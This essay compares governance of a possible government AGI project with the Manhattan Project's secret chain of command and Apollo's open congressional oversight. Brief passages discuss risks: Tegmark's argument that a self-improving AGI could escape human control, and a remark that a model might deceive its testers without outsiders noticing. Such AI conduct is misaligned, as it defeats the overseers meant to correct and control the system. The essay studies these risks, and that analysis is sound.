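# Apollo, CERN and DARPA as alternatives to a Manhattan-style AGI project

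## How the Manhattan Project was commanded, and why it is invoked for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some officials and analysts want governments to do more than regulate the companies trying to build such systems. They propose an AGI project, an organized effort to build AGI that one or more governments would direct or own, and they usually describe it by comparing it to an older institution. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret under the US Army. NASA, a civilian space agency, put people on the Moon through the Apollo program. CERN is a physics laboratory that its member states own together, and DARPA is a US defense agency that pays outside teams to do high-risk research.

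The main product of an AGI project would be a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so it matters a great deal who holds them and who may decide to use or release them. In late 2026, private companies including OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the head of each company decides alone whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people.

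People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, but in Gibbons's view the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a Manhattan Project-like program to reach AGI. Three months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". People who use the name this way mean a secret, centralized, military-run development program with one goal. That is a fair description of the wartime project, but it leaves out most of what a government would have to settle before copying it, starting with who could overrule whom.

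### The chain of command

Civilian scientists ran the American bomb effort for nearly three years before the Army took over. The effort began with a small advisory committee in October 1939 and received $6,000 of government money the following February. By the middle of 1941 Vannevar Bush was in charge, and his Office of Scientific Research and Development answered directly to President Franklin Roosevelt. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy, Roosevelt told Bush at a meeting in October 1941 to move as quickly as possible on research, but to come back for permission before starting production.

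A Top Policy Group of five set broad policy: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Harvard president James Conant. No senator or representative sat on it. Business at this level could be informal. Bush sent Roosevelt the decisive scientific findings in late November 1941, and Roosevelt returned them more than seven weeks later with a handwritten OK and an instruction to keep them in Bush's own safe.

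In June 1942 the group recommended giving construction to the Army's Corps of Engineers, and Roosevelt agreed. The Corps knew how to build large plants, and the project also needed secrecy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the program's leaders thought the Army was better prepared than any other wartime organization to enforce foolproof security. The Corps set up a new unit, the Manhattan Engineer District, under a cautious colonel who put off buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. Within two days, Groves moved to acquire the site.

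Bush worried that scientists would lose their access to decisions, so with Stimson's backing he created a Military Policy Committee to sit between Groves and the Top Policy Group. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were a general and an admiral. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, described himself as the committee's executive officer, carrying out its policies. The role made him formally subordinate to the committee, but it also let him prepare what his superiors read. In December 1942 Groves drafted the report that went to Roosevelt under Bush's name, and based on it Roosevelt approved about $500 million and full-scale plants.

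Below Groves, the project resembled a very large construction firm. DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, while Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the two main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Columbia, Chicago and the University of California did much of the research. These organizations kept their own managers and had some room to object. DuPont's executives told Groves they thought mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was unlikely, and they took the job only after he appealed to their patriotism. The Chicago physicists, who had designed the first reactor, were unhappy that a private firm would build and operate the production reactors, but they had to give way. Groves at first wanted the scientists at the weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, to serve as military officers, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. J. Robert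 Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose as the laboratory's director, did not especially mind the idea.

By 1945 Groves's authority extended well beyond construction. He headed the group that selected target cities, and he wrote the 25 July order sending out the bombers, which Stimson and Marshall then issued. His superiors could still overrule him. Stimson removed Kyoto from the group's target list because of its cultural importance, and raised the matter with the president as late as 24 July, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

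### Secrecy inside the project

Groves controlled the project mainly through compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information their task required. Bush's civilian committees had already adopted the rule in 1940 to match the practice of the armed services they worked for. Groves applied it to a workforce that had passed 100,000 by early 1945. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he also barred anyone from traveling between sites without his permission. Many employees found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

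Los Alamos was a partial exception to Groves's need-to-know rule. Oppenheimer held that the physicists could not solve hard problems without talking to each other, and he was allowed to hold weekly colloquia within the site. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads one of Oppenheimer's memos as an attempt to find a middle ground between Groves's rule and the open exchange that most scientists preferred.

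The people who ran the project's security also worked for Groves. John Lansdale, its head of counterintelligence, worked in the Army's intelligence office at the Pentagon but reported directly to Groves. When the War Department tried to end this arrangement in late 1943, Groves moved the whole unit into his own District. Earlier that year, in June, an Army counterintelligence officer in California, Boris Pash, had concluded that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party and offered replacing him as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's security clearance issued "without delay" and called him absolutely essential. He later explained that completing the bomb was the overriding consideration in every security decision. That was probably the right approach for an urgent bomb program, but it meant that Groves alone set both the pace of the work and how much risk was acceptable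 for its sake.

Soviet intelligence, with the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other agents supplying it, nonetheless knew far more about the project than Congress did.

### The money, Congress and Truman

By the end of the war the project had cost about $2.2 billion. Congress approved the money, mostly without knowing what it was for. The War Department drew the funds from two broad budget headings, one for the Army's engineers and one called "Expediting Production". To get the funding approved, Roosevelt allowed officials to tell seven members of Congress the project's general purpose. Groves listed them as four senators, the Speaker of the House, and the House majority and minority leaders. Stimson had spoken to the House leaders around the start of 1944. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview on the hidden funding, congressional leaders passed $800 million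 in secret.

Everyone else was told very little. Patterson (1945), then under secretary of war, described the routine to Stimson in his February *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. He had just asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the project was most secret, that the president had ordered it, and that it had so far cost $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several further questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

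One congressman, Representative Engel, did object. He sat on the subcommittee for military spending and had heard stories of waste. In 1944 he insisted on inspecting a site, until Patterson talked him out of it. A year later he said it was his duty to ask what the department was spending public money on, and he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met him with Groves and two friendlier congressmen, and told them that he himself did not know the nature of the project. Afterwards Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. He also suggested letting congressional leaders pick four discreet members for a general tour of the two main plants. Congress had some leverage, since officials plainly feared a public row over the appropriation, but Engel could not judge whether the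 project was worth the money.

Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise, because it let the project's managers make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge gives this view some support. To save time, Groves skipped the pilot stage for the plant, which used giant magnets for which the Army had borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. The first unit broke down so badly that he shut it off in December 1943 and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. An open program that failed on that scale would very likely have faced hearings, and perhaps a cut in funds. The plant recovered and went on to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but secrecy would have given it the same protection if it had never recovered.

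Harry Truman's case is the most awkward. As a senator he led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and it decided to visit the Hanford works. The War Department refused. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, Stimson then persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but Roosevelt still did not tell him about the bomb. He became president on 12 April and did not get a proper briefing until 25 April, when he was given forty-five minutes. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told him that within four months the country would in all probability have a weapon that could destroy a city. Groves had written two days earlier that the first bomb should be ready about 1 August, that an air unit had trained to drop it, and that the target had always been Japan.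 Truman had full legal power to stop the program, but he had inherited it with a delivery date already set.

### What happened to the dissenters

Germany's defeat in May 1945 removed the reason many of the scientists had joined. At the end of that month the Interim Committee, a group advising Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the bomb should be used against Japan without warning. Within days, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that other countries would have the bomb within years whatever the United States kept secret, that only an international agreement could give protection, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement depended on. The scientists proposed first showing the weapon to representatives of other nations in a desert or on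 a barren island. Even if an arms race was certain, they reasoned, the United States should delay its start and build up a longer lead.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the senior scientist overseeing the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticizing the report for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History finds it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report (*The Franck Report*, 2017). Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the text, later remembered a feeling of being behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

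Scientists did have some access to the officials considering how to use the bomb. Four leading scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised the Interim Committee as its Scientific Panel and told it that their colleagues disagreed. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) summarized the case for a demonstration in a couple of sentences, then rejected it because they could think of none likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in the matter and no special competence in politics. They may well have been right about the demonstration, but the committee received the dissenters' case mainly in a summary by people who had decided against it.

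Leo Szilard, the Chicago physicist who had helped start the project in 1939, tried to go around the hierarchy. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it to Truman. Szilard then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including Szilard, and 67 more signed at Oak Ridge before the military stopped the petition circulating there, on the grounds that the text implied a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Compartmentalization further reduced the number of signatures, because most employees did not know there was a bomb.

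Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. It passed from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and that neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

### Five questions

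Five questions come out of this history, and anyone proposing an AGI project, on whatever model, has to answer them.

1. Who gives the orders? In the Manhattan Project the president did, through Stimson and a handful of advisers, with Groves in command of almost everything below them. It was a short line, and everyone on it belonged to the executive branch.
2. Who pays? The public paid, through appropriations that Congress passed under other headings.
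3. Who is told? A few officials knew everything and seven legislators knew the purpose. British scientists, working at the project's sites under a wartime agreement signed at Quebec, knew much more than any senator.
4. Who can refuse or stop the work? The president could, and Stimson could strike out a target. A company could turn down a contract. Congress could withhold money, but nearly all its members lacked the facts that would have given them a reason to.
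5. Who answers for it afterwards? Truman told the public on the day of Hiroshima, and in 1946 Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. The petitioners faced a reckoning of their own. Few of them worked on weapons again, many because they could not get clearance, and surviving government lists sort them into "Important" and "Not Important".

Lessons from the 1940s may carry over to AGI only in part. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, warn that people who invoke Manhattan or Apollo borrow the authority of a success without showing that they are entitled to it. They attribute the bomb project's success to settled basic science, a clear goal, the rare expertise of refugees from Europe, almost unlimited money and fear of a Nazi bomb. Their point about money is now dated. They saw no AI project near the roughly $30 billion that the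 bomb would cost today, whereas Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. The other conditions are a good reason not to credit Groves's command structure with the result. A single case can show how a structure works, such as what happens to a complaint that has to pass through the man it is about, but it cannot show that the structure produced the success or would do so again. Martin and Halina themselves accept one parallel of this kind, that the specialists who build a technology often have little say in its use. The choice of case matters too. Nobody calls for a Superconducting Super Collider for AI, though it was also a huge public project, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion.

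## The case for a secret, military-run AGI project

The best-known official call for a new Manhattan Project, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, is mostly about money. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and it can only make recommendations. In its November 2024 report, the Commission put AGI first among 32 recommendations. Cleveland (2024) noted in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously.

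The USCC asked Congress, in the first item of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), to fund a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes superintelligence, so the program's goal was more ambitious than the term "AGI" suggests.

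The commissioners proposed two measures. One was multiyear contracting authority, with funding, so that the executive branch could sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Agencies normally depend on annual appropriations, and few companies would build a huge data center with only one year of funding promised. The other was a "DX" rating for items the AI industry needs. DX is the higher of two priority ratings that US law lets the government give certain defense orders. A DX order for chips or transformers would go ahead of commercial orders and most military ones, and suppliers generally have to accept it.

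The recommendation contains almost nothing about command. It names no director or lead agency, and does not specify whether the work would be secret, who would hold the model weights or who could halt a training run. The secretary of defense appears only as the official who assigns the rating. A government could adopt both measures and leave every decision about the AI itself with the companies. The commissioners asked for the kind of funding and priority claims on materials that the Manhattan Project had, but not for a military head like General Leslie Groves.

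At a hearing covered in The Washington Times (2024), Commissioner Michael Kuiken argued for urgency because the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. The proposal is no longer the commission's top recommendation. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about China's attempt to control the whole industry, from chips to weights. The AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) concern Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone may download) and chip exports, and do not include an AGI project.

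### Two fuller plans

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most developed argument for such a project in June 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He argues that once officials understand what AGI can do, they will not leave it to a start-up, just as they would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner's version is less military than the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests. He expects the leading AI companies and cloud providers to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that deals with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Democratic allies would join under something like the wartime Quebec agreement. Companies could pursue civilian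 uses later, as Boeing turned its bomber work into the 707 airliner. He concedes that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. He also thinks the country should probably not repeat the secrecy that kept Congress and the vice president uninformed, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

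The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank set up by former Google head Eric Schmidt, proposed something closer to the original Manhattan Project in its *Memos to the President* in January 2025. It wanted a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where the government would have ready access and where military permitting and engineering would speed construction. A general would lead the work and the president's AI czar would oversee it, an arrangement the think tank compared to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program for Covid-19 vaccines. A six-month steering committee, reporting directly to the president, would start several "moonshots" in parallel. The National Security Council would also draw up options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that rivals had weaponized against the United States. The memo gives Congress no role and leaves nationalization for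 officials to clarify.

### Aschenbrenner's predictions so far

Aschenbrenner put dates on his forecast, and the technical part has held up well. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it now does. He expected agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) already describes coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. He also predicted frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, another AI company.

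The political part of his forecast is behind the technical part. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and there are signs of this. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as ad hoc. Government ownership is also under discussion, but for a different reason. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats public stakes chiefly as a way to share the wealth from AI. The laboratories have not merged, no core team has moved to a secret site, and Congress has not appropriated trillions. He allowed for the project starting as late as 2028, so he may still be right.

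### Does AGI decide military power?

The first premise is that a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war. Aschenbrenner expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. The new threats he lists are superhuman hacking, engineered pathogens, and swarms of stealthy drones that could strike a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. If he is right, AGI is more like nuclear weapons than the internet, and defense has to come before commerce.

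There are serious doubts about this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. They also note skeptics' point that a brilliant design still has to get through procurement and production, and some analysts' view that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Aschenbrenner's own warnings about spies lend some support to that last view. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China could build an advantage from open models and factory data, even if export controls kept it short of computing power for training. In that case there would be no single race to win.

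The premise still matters despite these doubts. A government that saw even a modest chance of a decisive advantage would want some involvement in the work, and Aschenbrenner's forecast depends only on officials believing in that advantage.

### Can companies keep it from spies?

Aschenbrenner's main argument is security, which he says might justify the project by itself. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights once stealing them became the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. Protecting them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guarded data centers. Without such protection, he argues, a company's safety precautions are worthless, because a less careful government will be running the same model.

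American officials take the espionage threat seriously. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported testimony that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But extraction usually means asking a publicly sold model many questions and training another model on the answers, which guarding the weights does not prevent. A project that sold nothing to the public would prevent it, but would give up the revenue and civilian benefits. Secret projects can also be infiltrated, as the Manhattan Project was when Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The threat of espionage is therefore a good argument for government help with security, but a weaker one for government command.

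### Does superintelligence need a tested chain of command?

The third premise is that the government can be trusted with this power more than a private company can. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a company that controlled superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would by then be doing most of their jobs. He says the special boards meant to restrain AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. The US military has long had the means to seize power, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept it from doing so.

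He also argues from the need for quick decisions. Suppose safety tests on a new model are ambiguous and a three-month delay would settle the question, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current weights and is racing ahead. He does not think a regulator could handle such a decision. He is not confident that a government project could either, but he prefers it to a start-up.

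Aschenbrenner's worry about company heads deciding alone is probably the strongest part of his case, and Gibbons shares it despite rejecting the nuclear analogy. But it does not justify making the project secret or military. A civilian agency also answers to elected officials. Aschenbrenner's point about automation also applies to the armed forces. If AI replaces the employees who might refuse a chief executive, it can replace many of the officers and clerks who might refuse a president. The institutions he trusts also did much of their work in the open, and Szilard's petition shows how an objection can fare in secret. Aschenbrenner himself writes that almost no one has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

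### Would it start a race, or make one worse?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the day after the Commission published its report, calling an AGI race "a suicide race" (Tegmark 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). He argued that a system with better general thinking skills than people would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself. Nobody knows how to control such a system, so the winner of the race would lose power to AGI rather than gain it. Racing leaves no time to solve the control problem, and it rewards each side for handing more decisions to the machine. He would have the United States build "Tool AI" instead, to strengthen science, healthcare, industry and defense without giving up control.

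Tegmark overstates how far experts agree. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which is alarming but not a consensus. Tegmark's argument also counts as much against companies racing each other as against a military project. Aschenbrenner shares much of his fear but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that competing companies will not dare to pause, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. His case depends on whether the United States could get a lead that large and whether it would then slow down. A program whose stated purpose is racing seems unlikely to slow down.

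A declared military project might also create the competitor it was meant to beat. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They describe a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. AI is especially prone to this because states cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Each side has to guess how strong the other is, and secrecy makes the guesses worse. If Chinese officials also came to believe that a few months' lead decides wars, not racing would look to them like the most dangerous option.

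They might even consider attacking first. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes on data centers might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might still take the risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

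Defenders answer that the race already exists, so holding back would mean losing it. The Special Competitive Studies Project pointed to two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI, and complained that the United States had no national AGI program. In January 2026 the US defense secretary ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force, in a memo that refers in passing to "the AI arms race" as a settled fact. Singh (2026) objects in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so the claim rests on figures from firms that profit from it.

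The defenders are right that the United States and China are competing hard over models, chips and markets, but they have not shown that China has a state project to reach superintelligence. Two openly named research institutes are very different from the secret laboratory at Los Alamos. The House Committee on Homeland Security also describes the spread of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, which would be an odd choice for a government that expected a single secret AGI to decide the competition.

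The US and Chinese governments are still bargaining as well as competing. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. These agreements are thin, and a declared military project could easily wreck them. Such a project would probably make the existing competition more military and harder to slow.

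### The five questions

The three proposals give different answers, and some give none.

| | USCC | Aschenbrenner | Special Competitive Studies Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the orders? | No answer | The government, through a consortium of companies; the exact chain is open | The president, through an AI czar and a general |
| Who pays? | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Congress, in the trillions | New federal funds, plus a public bank to draw in private capital |
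| Who is told? | No answer | Congress and close allies, with the research itself secret | The president, the vice president's office and the National Security Council |
| Who can refuse or stop the work? | Congress, by withholding money | Congress, through money and confirmations; companies in theory | The president |
| Who answers for it afterwards? | No answer | Officials whom the Senate has confirmed | Program leaders, to the president |

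Aschenbrenner's imagined three-month delay is a good test of the fourth answer. Under the think tank's plan, a researcher with doubts about a training run would have to persuade a general whose job was to finish quickly, then an AI czar, then a president who was also hearing that China was catching up. Nobody outside that chain of command would know there was a decision to make. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, a few senators might know, but they could act only through the budget or the next confirmation vote, either of which could easily take more than three months.

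## The case for a civilian agency program on the model of Apollo

A government could spend as much on an AGI project as the United States spent on the atomic bomb without making the project secret or military. The usual model is Apollo, which NASA ran under a public statute with money that Congress appropriated openly. Supporters of a similar program for AGI expect it to be easier to question and correct than the Manhattan Project was. Apollo's history mostly supports this expectation, although three astronauts died before Congress learned of serious problems in part of the program.

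### How Apollo was governed

Congress took atomic energy away from the Army only after the bomb existed, but with space it chose civilians near the start. The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* declared that American activities in space should serve peaceful purposes and created NASA to direct them. Weapons and other defense work stayed with the Defense Department, and the president settled disputes over which agency should run a project. NASA's administrator and deputy administrator had to come from civilian life, and the Senate had to confirm both. The administrator worked under the president's direction, as Groves ultimately had.

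The bigger change from the Manhattan Project was greater openness. Congress required NASA to share information about its work as widely as practicable and appropriate, and to report twice a year. The president had to send Congress an annual account of the whole American space effort. These reports excluded classified information.

NASA also had to request its money in public every year, and Congress did not always grant the full amount. For fiscal year 1968, Congress gave the agency $511 million less than the administration had requested, including a $50 million cut to Apollo, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

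Companies built most of Apollo's hardware. North American Aviation made the second stage of the Saturn V rocket and the spacecraft that carried the crew, Grumman made the lunar lander, and hundreds of subcontractors supplied parts. NASA chose the main contractors, and Congress could question how it chose them. In 1961 a NASA board of 190 people preferred the Martin Company for the spacecraft, but James Webb, NASA's administrator, and three assistants overruled it. Webb had respectable reasons, since North American had more experience in space and had bid 30 to 40 percent less. But according to Time's *Space*, he had claimed that the board chose North American, and he admitted the truth only in 1967, when Senator Margaret Chase Smith questioned him.

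### The Apollo 1 fire

Smith was asking because of a fire that killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee on the evening of 27 January 1967. They were rehearsing a launch on the pad in Florida, inside a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen. The fire used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. Neither NASA nor North American had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team was standing by.

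Webb set up a review board the same day. Its chairman ran NASA's Langley Research Center, and six of the eight members worked for NASA. According to NASA's official history, *Chariots for Apollo*, the first list of members included an employee of North American and a Cornell scientist. The employee became a consultant instead, and the scientist withdrew when he learned that the work was full-time. Reporters correctly complained that NASA was investigating itself. NASA officials had also asked leading members of Congress to delay a full investigation until the board finished.

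Yet the board reported frankly, in almost 3,000 pages, on what had gone wrong. It never established what lit the fire, though an electrical arc was the most likely cause. It did find bad wiring, flammable material spread through the cabin, and poor design and workmanship. Investigators also found a wrench socket left in the spacecraft. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences took the harsh findings about NASA's management as evidence that the board had been objective.

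The day after the fire, the committee announced its own review, which ran alongside the board's. It questioned NASA officials in closed session on 7 February and then published the transcript. Public hearings continued into May, and a House subcommittee held more. NASA flew no crews for 20 months. It replaced the hatch, strictly limited flammable materials, and set up a flight safety office independent of the managers running the flights. Congress also ordered it to appoint a safety panel to advise the administrator on hazards. The manager of NASA's spacecraft program and the head of North American's space division both lost their posts, though Webb kept his. Apollo's published cost estimate rose by $472 million, mostly because of schedule delays.

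### The report Congress had not seen

The hearings also revealed a review of North American that NASA had kept from Congress for more than a year. Major General Samuel Phillips, the Air Force officer who directed Apollo from NASA headquarters, had led the review in late 1965. In the *Phillips Report*, Phillips (1965) told the company's president, Lee Atwood, that he could find no "substantive basis for confidence in future performance". Key hardware was more than a year late, the estimated cost of the rocket stage had more than tripled, and NASA's inspectors kept catching defects that the company's inspectors had missed. Phillips later testified that NASA had considered taking away part of the company's work, according to Time's *Space Blind Spot*.

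In February 1967 Senator Walter Mondale, acting on a reporter's tip, asked NASA about the review. The agency at first denied that any such report existed, according to a U.S. Capitol Visitor Center exhibit. Atwood told the House subcommittee in April that Phillips had not given the company a copy of any report, although Phillips's letter to him had enclosed ten copies of the findings. Officials then argued that the document was only a set of notes. Mondale pointed out that its text described it as a report at least ten times. He also complained that the committee had first obtained it from an unofficial source.

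Webb may have been telling the truth when he denied that there was a report, since NASA's history office concludes that he was apparently unaware of it. That is still worrying, because it means the head of the agency did not know what his own program director thought of the main spacecraft contractor.

NASA witnesses testified that the problems Phillips found had not led to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, because the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during his inspection. The committee did not resolve this question, but it held that NASA should have told it about the contractor's problems. Brooke and Percy were disturbed that these failings might never have been disclosed without the disaster. They suggested fixed triggers for notifying Congress, such as a projected 15 percent overrun on any contract above $20 million. An AGI project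 could use similar triggers, such as a failed safety test or a theft of model weights.

Thomas Baron, a North American inspector at the launch site, ranked lower than Phillips and fared worse. He compiled a 55-page list of faults and leaked it to reporters, and the company dismissed him three weeks before the fire. When he testified to the House subcommittee in April, a colleague contradicted him, but company officials later conceded that about half his charges were sound. Unlike Szilard's petition to Truman, his complaints reached elected officials, but too late to help the crew.

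Mondale's experience is the best evidence for the Apollo model. Truman and Engel had asked about the bomb project during the war, and officials talked them out of looking further. When Mondale asked about a NASA review, officials evaded his questions for about ten weeks but then described the review in public. He was helped by a free press, open hearings and NASA's legal duty to keep Congress informed, but also by an accident that nobody could hide. If model weights were stolen, or a model deceived its testers, outsiders might see no sign of it.

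### Chessen and Martell's proposal

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat working at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, proposed an Apollo-style AGI program in April 2025. They were replying to the U.S.-China Commission's call for a new Manhattan Project. They agree with the Commission that the United States should lead in AGI and want an effort as large as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. But they want its funding to spread AI through society, whereas a Manhattan-style project would concentrate it in one place.

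They first argue that people will not adopt AI they distrust, and that nothing would increase that distrust more than a secret, militarized program. Their example is American nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. The example is weaker than it looks because the industry's best-known American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened in a civilian plant under a public regulator, so civilian status did not protect the industry's reputation.

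They also expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon". Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they hold that national power depends on how well a country spreads such a technology through its economy. If so, hoarding AGI in a secret laboratory would waste most of its value. This contradicts Aschenbrenner's first premise, that a short lead could decide a war, but they assert the point more than they prove it, since a technology could be useful everywhere and also decide wars.

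They argue that the United States might lose a race to build the most data centers and power plants. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and, by their figures, was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. They would present AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavor to lower the risk of conflict. But they also want the United States to expand its energy production rapidly, which would mean competing with China at what they think it does best.

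The program has seven lines of work:

1. Spreading AI through society, with public education, shared tools for particular industries, and local offices to help small businesses, like those that advise farmers.
2. Civilian uses with measurable results, in teaching, health care, government and cyber defense.
3. Research on technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China finds a better one first.
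4. Safety and security research, including ways to protect models from theft.
5. A national store of data, including data from robots and records of how experts solve real problems.
6. More electricity, especially from nuclear fission.
7. Diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China.

None of the seven lines is for training an AGI system. Chessen and Martell do not name an agency to run the program, say who would own the weights, or give anyone the power to halt a training run. Congress could fund all seven lines and leave OpenAI or Anthropic in control of the finished system. That probably makes the plan easier to pass, since the companies would lose nothing by it. But it also makes the plan mainly an alternative use of public money, and Chessen and Martell would still have to say who is in charge. Apollo's arrangement, a Senate-confirmed administrator under the president, would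 answer that question, but they do not propose it.

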